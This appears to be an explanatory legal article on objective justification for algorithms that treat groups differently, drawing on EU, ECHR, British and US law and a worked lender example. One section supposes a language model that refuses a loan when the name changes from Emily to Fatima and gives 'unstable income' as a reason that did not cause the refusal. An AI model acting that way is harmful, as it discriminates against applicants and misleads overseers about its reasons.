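# Objective justification when an AI system treats groups differently

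## When a difference between groups needs a justification

Objective justification is a defence in discrimination law. If an employer, a bank or a public body applies one rule to everybody and the rule leaves a protected group worse off, the organisation may keep the rule if it can show that the rule pursues a legitimate aim by proportionate means. In European law the defence dates from a 1986 case about Bilka, a German department store that admitted only full-time staff to its pension scheme. *Algorithmic Unfairness through the Lens of EU Non-Discrimination Law* (Weerts, Xenidis and colleagues, 2023) describes the case as the one in which the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, introduced the idea of indirect discrimination. The scheme did not mention sex, but the Court reasoned that where far more women than men work part-time, such a rule mainly affects women. The store therefore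 had to show objective grounds for the rule that were unrelated to sex.

Employers, insurers and lenders now use computer models to score job applicants, price insurance and decide who gets a loan. The defence of objective justification covers these uses without a new statute. Kelly-Lyth (2023), in *Algorithmic discrimination at work*, argues that deploying an algorithm is a "practice" in the legal sense. A worker whom it disadvantages can therefore call on the employer to justify it, as with a written test.

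### The basic concepts

A protected characteristic is a trait, such as race, sex, age or disability, on which the law restricts different treatment. Which traits count depends on the country and the kind of decision. Britain's Equality Act 2010 lists nine: sex, race, age, disability, sexual orientation, religion or belief, gender reassignment, pregnancy and maternity, and being married or in a civil partnership. In employment, the EU directives cover racial or ethnic origin, sex, religion or belief, disability, age and sexual orientation. In the supply of goods and services, which includes loans, they cover only racial or ethnic origin and sex. Income is on neither the British list nor the EU one. In *Formalising Anti-Discrimination Law in Automated Decision Systems*, Sargeant and Magnusson (2025) imagine a lender whose algorithm turns an applicant down for using an Android phone instead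 of an Apple one. Neither poverty nor a person's spending habits is a protected characteristic, so British law does not forbid this, though many people would call it unfair.

Direct discrimination means treating someone worse because of a protected characteristic, as when a restaurant turns a customer away because of his ethnic origin. Indirect discrimination means applying a neutral rule that puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage without justification. For example, a police force that rejects all recruits under 1.70 metres applies the same rule to everyone but excludes most women. The Court of Justice has confirmed that such a rule falls under indirect discrimination.

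In American law, disparate treatment and disparate impact correspond loosely to direct and indirect discrimination. Kelly-Lyth (2025) notes in *Algorithmic discrimination* that disparate treatment requires an intention to discriminate or an explicit classification, while direct discrimination requires no intention.

The height rule also illustrates the four things an organisation must show to justify a rule objectively. First, the rule must have a legitimate aim, meaning a real and lawful goal unconnected with any wish to keep the group out. A police force, for example, may well want officers who can cope with physically demanding work. Second, the rule must be suitable, meaning that it helps achieve the aim. If taller recruits are no better at restraining a violent suspect, the height rule fails this requirement. Third, it must be necessary. A fitness test would pick out strong recruits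 of any height, so if it works about as well, the force does not need the height rule. Finally, the rule's benefits must outweigh its harms. Even if nothing else worked quite as well, a small improvement in average strength might not justify closing a profession to most women. How strictly courts apply these requirements, and who has to prove what, varies between Europe, Britain and the United States.

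### A lender and two groups of applicants

Suppose a lender uses a model to predict which applicants will default (fail to repay) and refuses everyone the model flags. The applicants belong to two groups, A and B, which differ in a characteristic that the law protects in lending, such as ethnic origin.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Would default | 200 | 400 |
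| Flagged and refused | 250 | 500 |
| Flagged correctly | 150 | 300 |
| Flagged wrongly | 100 | 200 |
| Approved | 750 (75%) | 500 (50%) |

A real lender could not fill in every row, because it never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid. In the figures supplied, group B is clearly at a disadvantage. Its approval rate is 25 percentage points lower, and 200 of its members are refused loans they would have repaid, compared with 100 in group A. Whether the model is also less accurate for group B depends on which fairness measure one uses.

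*What about fairness, bias and discrimination?*, guidance from the ICO, Britain's data protection regulator, describes a very similar case. A bank tests its credit model and finds that women tend to get lower scores. The regulator says the model would appear to be discriminatory, but may still be lawful under equality law if the bank can show that it is a proportionate means of achieving a legitimate aim.

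### Explaining a decision and justifying it

Suppose a refused applicant from group B asks the lender why. The lender could explain what caused the decision by saying that two missed payments and a short time in her present job pulled her score below the threshold. Or it could justify the decision, which means saying why it is acceptable. It might say that loans to people who cannot repay them hurt both sides, and that it looked for a gentler way to avoid such loans and found none that worked.

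The explanation for a decision and its justification can fail independently. "Her score fell because she belongs to group B" might be an accurate explanation, but it would defeat the lender's case. The passage about responsible lending might be sound as a policy but have no connection with what happened to this applicant.

A post-hoc rationalization justifies a decision with a reason that did not produce it. Suppose a loan officer dislikes an applicant's accent, decides to refuse her, then goes through her file and finds a missed payment. The bank might have been entitled to refuse her for the missed payment, but it did not cause the refusal. Kelly-Lyth observes that people can rationalize their decisions in this way, which is one reason why bias in human managers is so hard to prove. Kelly-Lyth is more hopeful about algorithms, because their true reasons are often identifiable and their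 training data can be inspected in a way that a manager's past cannot. That hope is reasonable for a scoring formula with a few dozen inputs, but less so for a system that writes out its own reasons in fluent prose.

Direct discrimination concerns the reasons for a decision, rather than the effects of a practice, which are the concern of indirect discrimination. A court therefore needs at least a partial explanation of the lender's decision before it can tell whether the lender may offer a justification.

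### Why accurate statistics do not rescue direct discrimination

An organisation that discriminates directly can hardly ever justify it. European employment law allows only narrow exceptions, mainly for jobs that truly require a person with a given characteristic, though it is somewhat more permissive about age. Whether the treatment counts as direct discrimination therefore often decides the case.

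Two versions of the lender's model could refuse exactly the same 750 people. One takes group membership as an input and deducts points for belonging to group B. The other uses repayment history, income and existing debts. The lender may point out that 40% of group B would default, against 20% of group A, as part of an argument that the second model's disparity reflects real differences in risk, but that fact does not help it justify the first model.

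The leading authority is the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Association Belge des Consommateurs Test-Achats ASBL and Others v Conseil des ministres* (2011), known as Test-Achats. A Belgian consumer organisation and two individuals brought the challenge. A 2004 EU directive banned insurers from charging men and women different premiums, but let member states opt out where "relevant and accurate actuarial and statistical data" showed that sex was a determining factor in the risk. Every member state allowed different premiums for at least one type of insurance. The statistical case for doing so was fairly strong, since women live longer on average and men cause more of the serious road accidents.

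In the non-binding opinion that came before the judgment in *Association Belge des Consommateurs Test-Achats ASBL and Others*, Advocate General Kokott (2010) argued against the use of such figures. Kokott noted that the Court did not appear ever to have accepted statistics alone as a justification for direct discrimination. Life expectancy depends heavily on work, diet, exercise and social conditions, and an insurer that prices by sex is using sex as a substitute for these things because they are harder to measure. In Kokott's view, neither convenience nor the prospect of higher premiums for some customers excuses this. Kokott argued that nobody would accept a health insurer that set premiums by skin colour on the ground that the risk of skin cancer varies with it, and added that the US Supreme Court had reached a similar result on pension funds more than thirty years earlier.

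The Court struck down the opt-out on narrower grounds, with effect from 21 December 2012. The directive was based on the premise that men and women are in comparable situations for premiums, and an exemption with no time limit worked against the directive's purpose. The opt-out was invalid even though it had required accurate statistics from the start, and the Court did not need to decide how good those statistics would have to be.

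In its *Guidelines on the application of Council Directive 2004/113/EC to insurance* (2011), the European Commission interpreted the ruling as allowing insurers to use sex in the aggregate, for instance to work out how much money to hold in reserve, as long as no individual's premium depends on it. The Commission also took the view that the ruling did not affect a separate provision on occupational pensions, which lets benefits differ by sex on actuarial grounds, or the use of age and disability in insurance, which EU law did not then regulate. So what accurate data can justify depends partly on what the legislature has already decided about the two groups. The Commission also said that insurers may keep using features that correlate with sex if those features are "true risk factors in their own right".

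### Why deleting the characteristic does not settle the matter

Removing the protected characteristic from the data often does little to make a model neutral. The ICO gives the example of a model that recommends redundancies based on working hours. If more women than men in the sector work part-time, the model's recommendations can differ by sex even though its data doesn't record sex. Working hours are then a proxy, a feature that carries information about a protected characteristic. A modern model may combine dozens of weak proxies into a strong one that nobody chose. *Race-Aware Algorithms*, an American law review article, reports a scholarly consensus that blinding a model to race or sex will not prevent discriminatory effects, and adds that removing the information makes bias harder to detect.

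Most proxies expose an organisation to a claim of indirect discrimination, which it can answer with a justification. But courts in Europe and Britain treat a criterion that is inseparable from a protected characteristic as if it were the characteristic, so using it is direct discrimination. In *Dekker* (1990), the Court of Justice decided that an employer who turns down a woman because she is pregnant discriminates directly on grounds of sex, whatever the employer intended. The standard British case, *James v Eastleigh*, concerned a public swimming pool that let people in free once they had reached the state pension age. That age was then 60 for women and 65 for men, so men between 60 and 64 paid and women of the same age did not. This was direct discrimination, even though the discount was meant to help pensioners. Lord Mance, a judge of the UK Supreme Court, later said in a case about a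 school's admissions that a decision on an inherently racial ground is direct discrimination "however worthy or benign the motive".

Weerts, Kelly-Lyth and colleagues (2024), in *Unlawful Proxy Discrimination*, find no single reliable test in the case law for how close the connection between a criterion and a protected characteristic must be. British judges look for an exact correspondence, meaning that everyone the criterion disadvantages must have the characteristic. Not everyone with the characteristic has to be disadvantaged, and in the swimming-pool case most men were unaffected. The Court of Justice accepted a somewhat looser correspondence in *WABE*, a case on dress rules at work. It held that a ban on all visible signs of belief was not direct discrimination on grounds of religion, but that a ban on large, conspicuous signs was liable to be, because some religions require them. The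 correspondence there is close but not exact, since someone might wear a large sign for political reasons. In *Jyske Finans*, however, the Court refused to treat a person's country of birth as a stand-in for ethnic origin, since a country may have many ethnic groups.

Weerts and colleagues turn these cases into a two-part test for models. The first part, proxy capacity, is whether a feature or combination of features is inseparable from the characteristic. Courts often test this by asking whether the person would have met the criterion but for her sex, race or religion. Having attended a school that once took only boys is weak evidence of a person's sex if the school now admits girls, but combined with being over fifty, it may identify only men. The second part, proxy use, is whether the feature had a significant influence on the worse outcome, though it need not have been the main cause.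 For example, a photograph contains information about skin colour, but a face recognition model may or may not use that information in a way that disadvantages anyone.

In one worked example, researchers measured how much each feature in a 1994 census extract reveals about a person's sex, on a scale from 0 (nothing) to 1 (everything). The extract covers 48,842 people, and researchers often use it as a test bed. The highest score was only 0.271, for a field recording the person's relationship to the head of the household. Yet two of the possible entries in that field are "husband" and "wife", which match sex almost perfectly. An auditor who ignored every feature scoring under 0.5 would miss this. If a lender's model deducted points for "wife", it would very probably discriminate directly, and the lender could not defend it by showing that wives default more often.

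Fagan (2025), in *Proxy Discrimination After Students for Fair Admissions*, finds that American law has no clear test for variables that stand in for race. He proposes that courts compare models and prefer the one with the weakest total proxy power.

### Are most algorithms direct or indirect discriminators?

Far more models have learned a pattern unfavourable to a group from features that merely correlate with group membership than from inseparable proxies. Most European writers have treated the correlation-based cases as indirect discrimination. Kelly-Lyth lists Xenidis and Senden, Zuiderveen Borgesius, and Hacker, as well as an earlier article of Kelly-Lyth's own, among those that have regarded direct discrimination as less important here.

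There is a good case for treating a model's unequal results as indirect discrimination. A trained model applies one formula to everybody, usually without the characteristic among its inputs. Its builders need not have intended the result, and the harm appears in outcome statistics. This closely fits the standard description of a neutral practice with unequal effects. Under this approach, the claimant also doesn't have to prove what happened inside the model, and the organisation can keep a useful system if it is proportionate.

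Adams-Prassl, Binns and Kelly-Lyth (2022) challenge this consensus in *Directly Discriminatory Algorithms*. They call a narrow focus on indirect discrimination undesirable and legally flawed, and argue that some forms of bias in widely used algorithms may be direct discrimination. Part of their argument rests on inseparable proxies. For example, a hiring model that marks an applicant down for having attended a girls' school does the same thing as a clerk who follows the employer's instruction to deduct five points for it. The employer would be liable for the clerk's deduction whatever the clerk was thinking.

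The more ambitious part concerns bias that a model inherits. British law, and EU law less explicitly, already treats unconscious bias as direct discrimination, so a manager who unknowingly marks women down cannot rely on a justification. An employer might then train a model on that manager's past ratings, and the model might learn to reward slow speech, active verbs and certain sports because the people the manager favoured had those traits. If the model counted as a neutral practice, the employer would gain a defence that the manager never had, and it is hard to see why automation should provide one.

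The difficulty is telling an inherited prejudice from a real predictor, as Kelly-Lyth concedes with an example. Slow speech might go with high sales, but if that is because clients prefer to buy from men, a model that predicts sales is partly predicting sex. The 2024 paper on proxies, which the same three researchers wrote with Weerts, leaves this second kind of case aside on the ground that judges have decided unconscious bias cases by intuition and left no test that could be applied to a machine.

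Campbell and Smith (2022), in *Distinguishing Between Direct and Indirect Discrimination*, draw the boundary differently. They propose that a person discriminates directly by treating someone adversely and regarding the protected characteristic as a factor in favour of doing so. A scoring formula does not regard anything as a reason, and its designers may never have thought about sex. On this account, most algorithmic discrimination would be indirect, which makes the argument harder to defend. But the account seems hard to reconcile with the swimming-pool case, where the council need not have had any view about men.

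The lender's legal position depends heavily on what the model learned to predict. A model that learned from recorded defaults, using income, debts and repayment history, fits indirect discrimination better, so the lender can argue that the difference is justified. A model that learned from the past decisions of loan officers, some of whom disliked lending to group B, is the kind of case Adams-Prassl and colleagues have in mind. The two models might refuse many of the same people. In *From Estimation to Discrimination*, Sargeant (2026) urges lawyers to give more weight to the design choices inside a model instead of looking only at its outputs. The choice of what to predict is one of the most important.

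### A language model that reacts to a name

Suppose the lender replaces its scoring model with a large language model that reads the whole application as text and writes a recommendation. An auditor submits the same application twice, with only the applicant's name changed from Emily to Fatima. The recommendation goes from approval to refusal.

The auditor has strong evidence of proxy use, since only the name in the file changed. One pair of files proves little, because language models can give different answers to the same question. But if the refusals recur across many files and names, and swapping Emily for another name from the same group does not lead to refusals, the name is causing them.

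Proxy capacity is harder to establish, because a name is seldom inseparable from a protected characteristic in the strict British sense. Some first names come very close to being inseparable from sex, but few surnames are that closely tied to ethnic origin. After *Jyske Finans*, a claimant would also struggle to persuade the Court of Justice that a single criterion amounts to ethnicity. Gerards and Xenidis, quoted by Kelly-Lyth, point out that the Court has never said whether an overlap of 80% or 90% would be enough. The "but for" question is more favourable to the claimant, since most women would have a different first name if they had been born male.

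A loan officer who approves Emily and refuses Fatima on identical applications discriminates directly if the name influences her as a sign of ethnic origin, even if she has never noticed it. The claim does not depend on every Fatima sharing that origin. The argument for treating a model the same way is stronger when it responds to names than when it produces an ordinary credit score, because income is relevant to repayment in any group, while a name has no evident relevance except through what it suggests about the person. A name could also suggest age or social class, but those are unlikely to explain much of a pattern that follows ethnic lines across many names. In Europe and Britain, a consistent pattern of this kind is therefore best classed as direct discrimination, though the case law does not yet require that conclusion. In the United States, the claimant would have more trouble and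 might have to rely on disparate impact, because lawyers dispute whether disparate treatment covers implicit bias at all.

Even if a court treated the case as indirect discrimination, the lender's position would depend on what it had to justify. It could defend the language model as a whole by citing its accuracy across thousands of loans. But it would have very little to say in defence of the model's sensitivity to names, which serves no aim of the lender's and could be avoided with almost no effort by deleting the name before the model reads the file. A claimant would therefore do well to define the practice narrowly, as the model's sensitivity to names.

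The recommendation may list "unstable income" as the reason for refusing Fatima. Even if unstable income could justify a refusal, it does not explain this one, because the model approved Emily, whose income was the same.

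## How strict the test is in Europe, Britain and the United States

A lender that has to justify its model will face similar questions in Europe, Britain and the United States about what the model is for, whether it works, and whether a less harmful alternative would have been enough. The legal systems differ in how strong the justification must be and in which side loses when neither has the evidence, as often happens with computer models.

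### The European Union

In *Bilka-Kaufhaus v Webers Von Hartz* (1986), the case about the department store's pension scheme, the European Court of Justice told national courts to check that the employer's measures "correspond to a real need on the part of the undertaking" and are appropriate and necessary for meeting that need. The Court accepted that Bilka's aim of employing as few part-time workers as possible could justify the scheme if Bilka proved all three points, and left the German courts to find the facts.

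EU lawmakers later put almost the same formula into the equality directives. Its fullest application is *CHEZ* (2015), a case about electricity meters in a Bulgarian town. The supplier, CHEZ, fixed its meters less than two metres above the ground in most districts, but in districts where most residents were Roma it put them on pylons, six or seven metres up, where customers could hardly read them. A non-Roma shopkeeper in one of these districts brought the complaint.

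The Court held that the practice was direct discrimination if the company had adopted or kept it for reasons connected with the residents' ethnic origin. In case the Bulgarian court found otherwise, the judges also considered whether CHEZ could justify it. They accepted that CHEZ's aims of preventing tampering, illegal connections and accidents were legitimate. But the company had offered no proof of the tampering, saying it was "common knowledge". The Court required it to prove that the tampering had happened, how widespread it was, and why a major risk remained some 25 years after the practice began.

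The high meters probably deterred tampering, so suitability was not a problem. Necessity was harder to show. Bulgaria's equality body reported that other suppliers had lowered their meters again and used other techniques. If those techniques prevented tampering, CHEZ's practice was unnecessary. Even if nothing else worked as well, the Bulgarian court had to weigh the harm. The practice stigmatised a whole district, although most residents had done nothing wrong, and kept residents from monitoring their own consumption. The Court thought the practice looked disproportionate for these reasons, but left the final decision to the Bulgarian court.

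A credit model does something similar if it lowers the score of everyone in a postcode because many earlier borrowers there defaulted, since it penalises residents for other people's defaults. The lender would need figures to show that the risk exists and is current. Where the disadvantage is linked to ethnicity, courts must interpret objective justification strictly.

The claimant must first establish facts from which a court may presume discrimination. It is enough that the practice disadvantages a considerably larger proportion of one ethnic group, even if the disadvantage is not especially serious. The defendant must then prove that there was no breach. The Court added that national judges must not let a defendant's refusal to disclose information defeat the purpose of the directive. This helps people who complain about a model, since the company usually holds all the evidence about how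 the model works.

### The European Court of Human Rights

The European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg, which is separate from the EU's courts, hears complaints against states under the European Convention on Human Rights. It asks whether a difference in treatment has an "objective and reasonable justification", meaning that it pursues a legitimate aim by reasonably proportionate means. The Court interprets this requirement as strictly as possible when the difference is based on race or ethnic origin. It holds that a difference based exclusively or decisively on a person's ethnic origin can never be justified.

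In *D.H. and Others v Czech Republic* (2007), the European Court of Human Rights' leading case on indirect discrimination, eighteen Roma children from Ostrava complained that the authorities had sent them to special schools for children with learning difficulties, largely on the results of psychological tests. According to a survey of head teachers, 50.3% of Roma pupils in the city went to such schools, against 1.8% of other pupils. The government objected that the figures reflected the head teachers' opinions. The Court accepted that the figures might not be entirely reliable, but found that they showed a clear trend, which other reports confirmed, and that the government had no better ones. The government therefore had to show that the difference came from objective factors unrelated to ethnic origin.

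The government argued that every child had taken the same tests. But the Czech authorities had acknowledged that the tests were designed for the majority population and often led to Roma children of average or above-average intelligence being placed in special schools. The Court declined to rule on the science of the tests, but it found at least a danger that they were biased, so the government could not rely on them. It also did not accept that parents had waived their children's right to equal treatment by signing a pre-printed consent form.

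Under the Convention, a state that sorts people with a model therefore needs evidence that the model measures what it should in the group that does badly. High accuracy across the whole population would not answer the objection in *D.H.* if most of that population belonged to the majority. This court has no direct jurisdiction over a private lender, but it would have jurisdiction over a public body that used the same model to allocate housing or school places.

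### Britain

Under section 19 of the Equality Act 2010, a practice that puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage is unlawful if the organisation "cannot show it to be a proportionate means of achieving a legitimate aim". Under section 136, if there are facts from which a court could conclude, without any other explanation, that discrimination occurred, the court must find that it did unless the defendant proves otherwise. The standard of proof is the ordinary civil one, more likely than not.

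In *Essop and others v Home Office (UK Border Agency)* (2017), the UK Supreme Court held that people claiming indirect discrimination do not have to explain why a requirement disadvantages their group, which matters a great deal for opaque systems. Civil servants at the Home Office had to pass a general skills test before they could apply for promotion to certain grades. Black and minority ethnic candidates passed at 40.3% of the white candidates' rate, and candidates aged 35 or over passed at 37.4% of the younger candidates' rate. In each case the probability of such a result by chance was 0.1%. Nobody knew the reason, and the Home Office argued that the 49 claimants had to find it. Lady Hale, who gave the judgment, pointed out that no British definition of indirect discrimination had ever required such an explanation. She compared the test to a job requirement of a high chess grade, which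 would disadvantage women because they have on average achieved lower grades than men, although there is no generally accepted account of why.

A claimant challenging a machine-learning model is often in the same position as the civil servants in *Essop*. She can show that the model approves fewer people from her group, but she can't find out which of its thousands of parameters are responsible. Under *Essop* she doesn't have to, and the organisation must justify the practice even if nobody knows what causes the disparity.

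The employer won a second appeal, which the Court decided in the same judgment. Mr Naeem, a Muslim prison chaplain, complained about a pay scale that rewarded length of service. Muslim chaplains earned £31,847 on average and Christian chaplains £33,811, because the Prison Service had given Muslim chaplains salaried posts only since 2002. When Mr Naeem joined the salaried staff, it took 17 years to climb the scale, and the service was gradually cutting this to six. According to the New Law Journal, the Court found that his disadvantage was no more than necessary while the service moved to the shorter scale. An organisation replacing an unfair system might therefore be able to justify some of that system's effects for a time.

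The main authority on how closely a court examines the justification itself is the UK Supreme Court's *Homer v Chief Constable of West Yorkshire Police* (2012). Mr Homer, a retired detective inspector, worked as a legal adviser on a police database. In 2005 his employer introduced a new top grade that required a law degree, and in 2006 it denied him that grade because he had no law degree. He was 62 and due to retire at 65, and a part-time degree would have taken him at least four years. The Court held that the rule put people aged 60 to 65 at a disadvantage because of their age, then considered whether the employer could justify it.

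A British employer may rely on a real business need, and the rule must be "(reasonably) necessary" to meet it. The word "reasonably" gives employers some room, but the tribunal must still weigh the employer's needs against the discriminatory effect for itself, rather than just ask whether a reasonable employer might have thought the rule justified. The UK Supreme Court also criticised the first tribunal for treating "appropriate", "necessary" and "proportionate" as interchangeable, although a rule can suit its aim and still go further than it needs to.

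*Homer* also shows why the aim needs a precise description. The employer wanted to recruit and retain good staff. Requiring a degree might attract new graduates, but it was much less clear how it would help to keep an adviser who had done the job for a decade without a degree. The Court sent the case back to the tribunal. The employment law publisher Brightmine reports that the tribunal decided the employer had not justified the rule.

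*Homer* used an older test with three questions. In 2013, in a case about Bank Mellat, an Iranian bank that the Treasury had shut out of the British financial market, the Supreme Court set out four:

1. Is the aim important enough to justify limiting a protected right?
2. Is there a rational connection between the measure and the aim?
3. Could a less intrusive measure have served the aim without unacceptably compromising it?
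4. Do the measure's harms to the people affected outweigh the good it is likely to do?

In 2015 the Court used the same structure in an Equality Act case about the eviction of a disabled tenant. An organisation can pass the first three questions and still lose on the fourth. The last part of the third question matters when choosing between models, because an alternative can count even if it serves the aim slightly less well.

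In Britain, saving money is not enough on its own to justify discrimination. The Court of Appeal confirmed this in *Heskett v Secretary of State for Justice* (2020), but it allowed an employer to rely on a genuine need to live within its means. The two can be hard to tell apart. A lender could not keep a discriminatory model just because a replacement would be expensive, but it could argue that the replacement would lead to so many defaults that it could not sustain its lending.

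### The United States before 2026

Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 prohibits employers from discriminating by race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. In *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), the US Supreme Court interpreted it to cover disparate impact. A power company required a high school diploma or a pass in a general intelligence test for certain jobs. Both requirements disproportionately excluded black applicants, and neither was significantly related to how well people did the work. The lower courts had found no intention to discriminate, but the Supreme Court held that good intentions do not excuse practices that operate as "built-in headwinds" against a group. The employer had to show business necessity, which the Court tied to job performance.

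*Wards Cove Packing Co. v. Atonio* (1989) made these claims much harder to win. At an Alaskan salmon company, nonwhite workers held most of the cannery jobs and white workers held most of the other, better jobs. The Court held that this imbalance was not enough by itself to support a claim, and that the workers had to identify the specific practice that caused it. It also held that the employer only had to produce some evidence of a business justification, and that the workers then had to persuade the court that the justification was inadequate.

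Congress reversed the second of these changes in the Civil Rights Act of 1991 and left the first largely in place. Since then a Title VII claim has had three steps:

1. The claimant demonstrates that a particular employment practice causes a disparate impact.
2. The employer demonstrates that the practice is "job related for the position in question and consistent with business necessity".
3. If the employer succeeds, the claimant can still win by showing that there is an alternative with less impact which would serve the employer's needs, and that the employer refuses to adopt it.

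The main difference from Europe is that the claimant has to find the alternative at the third step. Courts also have no separate stage for asking whether a necessary practice does too much harm. Congress did not define "job related" or "business necessity", and most of the current dispute is about how strict a standard they set.

### The Justice Department's new reading

The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel gives legal advice to the rest of the executive branch. On 9 June 2026 it answered a request from the chair of the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the agency that enforces Title VII. The answer, *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), concludes that the EEOC's long-standing approach is unconstitutional.

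The Office argues that disparate impact liability encourages quotas. Nearly every hiring practice affects some group more than others, so an employer who may be liable for unequal results has a reason to adjust those results by race. The Office argues that the government may not push private employers into discrimination that the Constitution forbids the government itself to practise. In its view, disparate impact can be used only to "smoke out" practices that carry a significant likelihood of intentional discrimination. The phrase comes from Justice Scalia's separate opinion in *Ricci v. DeStefano*. The Office also cites as support *Louisiana v. Callais*, a 2026 Supreme Court decision that narrowed a voting rights law in a similar way.

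The Office then sets out three limits, all of which it treats as essential. Under the most important, which concerns business necessity, an employer need only show that its practice is "rational, convenient, or helpful for serving a valid business purpose". Background checks, aptitude tests, SAT scores and similar selection procedures are presumptively job-related, and only a practice with no plausible connection to the job can create liability. The presumption also covers high school graduation, one of the two requirements that the Supreme Court struck down in *Griggs*.

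The second limit is that claimants must identify the specific practice when they file, allege facts that plausibly connect it with the disparity, and later prove that it caused the disparity. The third is that a claimant must prove that another practice would have less impact and work "just as well", taking account of its cost and other burdens. If the alternative's cost or effectiveness is reasonably debatable, the employer wins.

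On this reading, an employer rarely needs a validation study, meaning research into whether a test predicts performance at work. Federal guidelines from 1978 had made such studies the main way to defend a test with unequal results. The Office of Legal Counsel counts between 19 and 34 "essential" documentation requirements, depending on the type of study, and considers the whole scheme unlawful. In its summary for employers, the Justice Department said they can use tests generally related to job performance without fear of violating Title VII simply because groups score differently.

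The opinion does not mention AI, but it could greatly affect AI hiring tools. A company that buys résumé-screening software could claim the presumption that selection procedures are job-related without ever checking whether the software picks good workers. But the presumption fits such software less well than it fits the Office's own examples. It is easy to see why a knowledge test might be relevant to a job, whereas a model may rank people by patterns that nobody can explain, and it is unclear whether correlation alone would make those patterns plausibly job-related.

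### The critics, and whom the opinion binds

On 1 July 2026 a group of former EEOC leaders, including the former chairs Charlotte Burrows and Jenny Yang, published a reply, which the law firm Husch Blackwell summarises in its bulletin *EEOC Rescinds 40-Year-Old Guidance* (2026). The former leaders argue that Title VII has never been only about motive, because since 1964 it has also prohibited practices that "deprive or tend to deprive" people of opportunities. They object that the Office relies on an opinion by Justice Scalia that no other justice joined, and on a redistricting case with little bearing on employment. They also see no evidence that the established rules force employers to decide by race. On AI, they call disparate impact "one of the few legal guardrails" that make employers examine automated decision systems, and warn that the Office's standard would let employers use screening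 tools that nobody has properly validated.

The weakest part of the opinion is its presumption that selection procedures are job-related. Under the 1991 Act the employer must "demonstrate" business necessity, which the Act defines as meeting the burdens of both production and persuasion. The presumption shifts much of that burden back to the claimant, which is close to what Congress undid when it overrode *Wards Cove*. The National Women's Law Center's *The Office of Legal Counsel's Opinion* similarly objects that the Office draws its limits partly from *Wards Cove*, although Congress rejected that decision's rule on who must prove the justification.

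The Office's other arguments are stronger. Congress kept the requirement that plaintiffs identify a specific practice. In *Inclusive Communities*, a 2015 housing case, a majority of the Supreme Court wrote that liability based solely on a statistical disparity would raise serious constitutional questions, and that defendants need leeway to explain the valid interests behind their policies. A court could accept that concern and still require an employer to prove that its test predicts something relevant. *Callais* suggests that the present Supreme Court may go further, but it has not done so for Title VII.

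The opinion guides federal agencies, but it does not amend Title VII, overrule *Griggs* or bind any court, and private claimants can still sue. Husch Blackwell stresses these limits in advising employers not to restructure their practices around the opinion. Courts sometimes reject the Office's views. The National Women's Law Center cites a federal court in California that refused in March 2026 to follow the Office's interpretation of the statute that funds the consumer finance regulator. The Office also expressly left age discrimination out of the opinion and accepted that statistics can still be evidence of intentional discrimination.

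### Enforcement, Workday and the states

Federal agencies had begun to withdraw from disparate impact before the opinion. An executive order of April 2025 required several agencies, including the housing department (HUD) and the Federal Trade Commission, to review pending cases that relied on disparate impact. In September 2025 the EEOC instructed its staff to close complaints based on disparate impact alone, and in January 2026 HUD proposed to delete its disparate impact rules. On 30 June 2026 the EEOC rescinded two documents explaining when employers could lawfully take voluntary affirmative action. A worker with a sound claim can still sue, but will probably have to pay for statistical experts without the government's help.

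The most closely watched private case is *Mobley v. Workday*, in the federal court in San Francisco. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, says he applied for more than a hundred jobs through Workday's hiring software and every employer turned him down. One rejection arrived at 1.50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied. Workday argued that it only supplies software and that its customers make the decisions. In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin ruled that Workday could be liable as the employers' agent because, on Mobley's account, its tools did part of the screening. She dismissed his claim of intentional discrimination but let the disparate impact claims go ahead. In May 2025 she allowed the age claim to proceed on behalf of other applicants over 40. Workday told the court that its tools had rejected 1.1 billion applications in the relevant period.

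Workday denies that its software discriminates, and neither ruling decided whether the software disadvantages older people or whether anyone could justify using it. The age claim falls outside the Office of Legal Counsel's opinion. In age cases, the Supreme Court already applies a looser test than Title VII's, under which an employer need only have relied on a reasonable factor other than age, but the employer must prove that it did. If courts adopted the Office's presumption for race and sex, applicants could find a biased hiring tool easier to challenge for its effect on older people than for its effect on Black people or women.

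The Supreme Court will hear a case that could affect the other kind of claim, intentional discrimination. It agreed on 19 October 2026 to consider a challenge to admissions at four selective schools in Montgomery County, Maryland, according to ABC News' *Supreme Court to hear case on race in middle school admissions* (2026). The policy does not mention race, but pupils at more affluent schools, where Asian American children are concentrated, need higher test scores to enter the lottery for places. The lower courts dismissed the case because Asian American pupils were not underrepresented relative to their share of applicants. The justices will consider whether a group must show disproportionate harm to prove that a race-neutral policy was intentionally discriminatory. Their decision could matter to a public body that adjusts a model to change its racial results, but it will not settle what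 counts as business necessity.

State law can be stricter than federal enforcement. Since January 2026 Illinois has prohibited employers from using AI that has a discriminatory effect in hiring and other employment decisions, and from using postal codes as a proxy for protected groups. Under California's employment regulations, in force since October 2025, whether an employer tested for bias is relevant to its defence. Colorado's AI Act, signed in May 2024, was meant to go further by requiring developers and users of high-risk systems to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination, but the legislature postponed it and it had still not taken effect by May 2026.

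### The lender under each standard

Suppose the lender defends its model with the same evidence in Europe, Britain and the United States. Its file contains a statement of its aim, which is to limit losses from default, and a study of how well the model predicts default. Of the 750 applicants the model flagged, 450 (60%) would default, and the rate is the same in both groups. Of the 1,250 it approved, 150 (12%) would default. A real lender would have to estimate the rate for flagged applicants. The file contains nothing about alternatives, because the lender never looked for any. The claimant, a member of group B, has the two groups' approval rates, 75% and 50%, but no access to the model.

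In the United States, Title VII covers jobs, while the Equal Credit Opportunity Act covers loans. The Supreme Court has never decided whether that Act extends to disparate impact. In November 2025 the federal consumer finance regulator proposed to remove disparate impact from its rules under the Act. For comparison, the last two rows apply the Title VII standards to the loan.

| Standard | What the lender must prove | Who must deal with alternatives | Likely result |
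|---|---|---|---|
| EU law | A legitimate aim and a suitable, necessary and proportionate model, interpreted strictly for ethnic origin | The lender | Fails on necessity |
| European Convention, if the lender were a public body | An objective and reasonable justification, as strict as possible for ethnic origin | Mainly the state | Uncertain |
| Equality Act | A legitimate aim and a reasonably necessary model, with the court doing the weighing | The lender | Probably fails |
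| Title VII as enacted in 1991 | Business necessity | The claimant | Passes |
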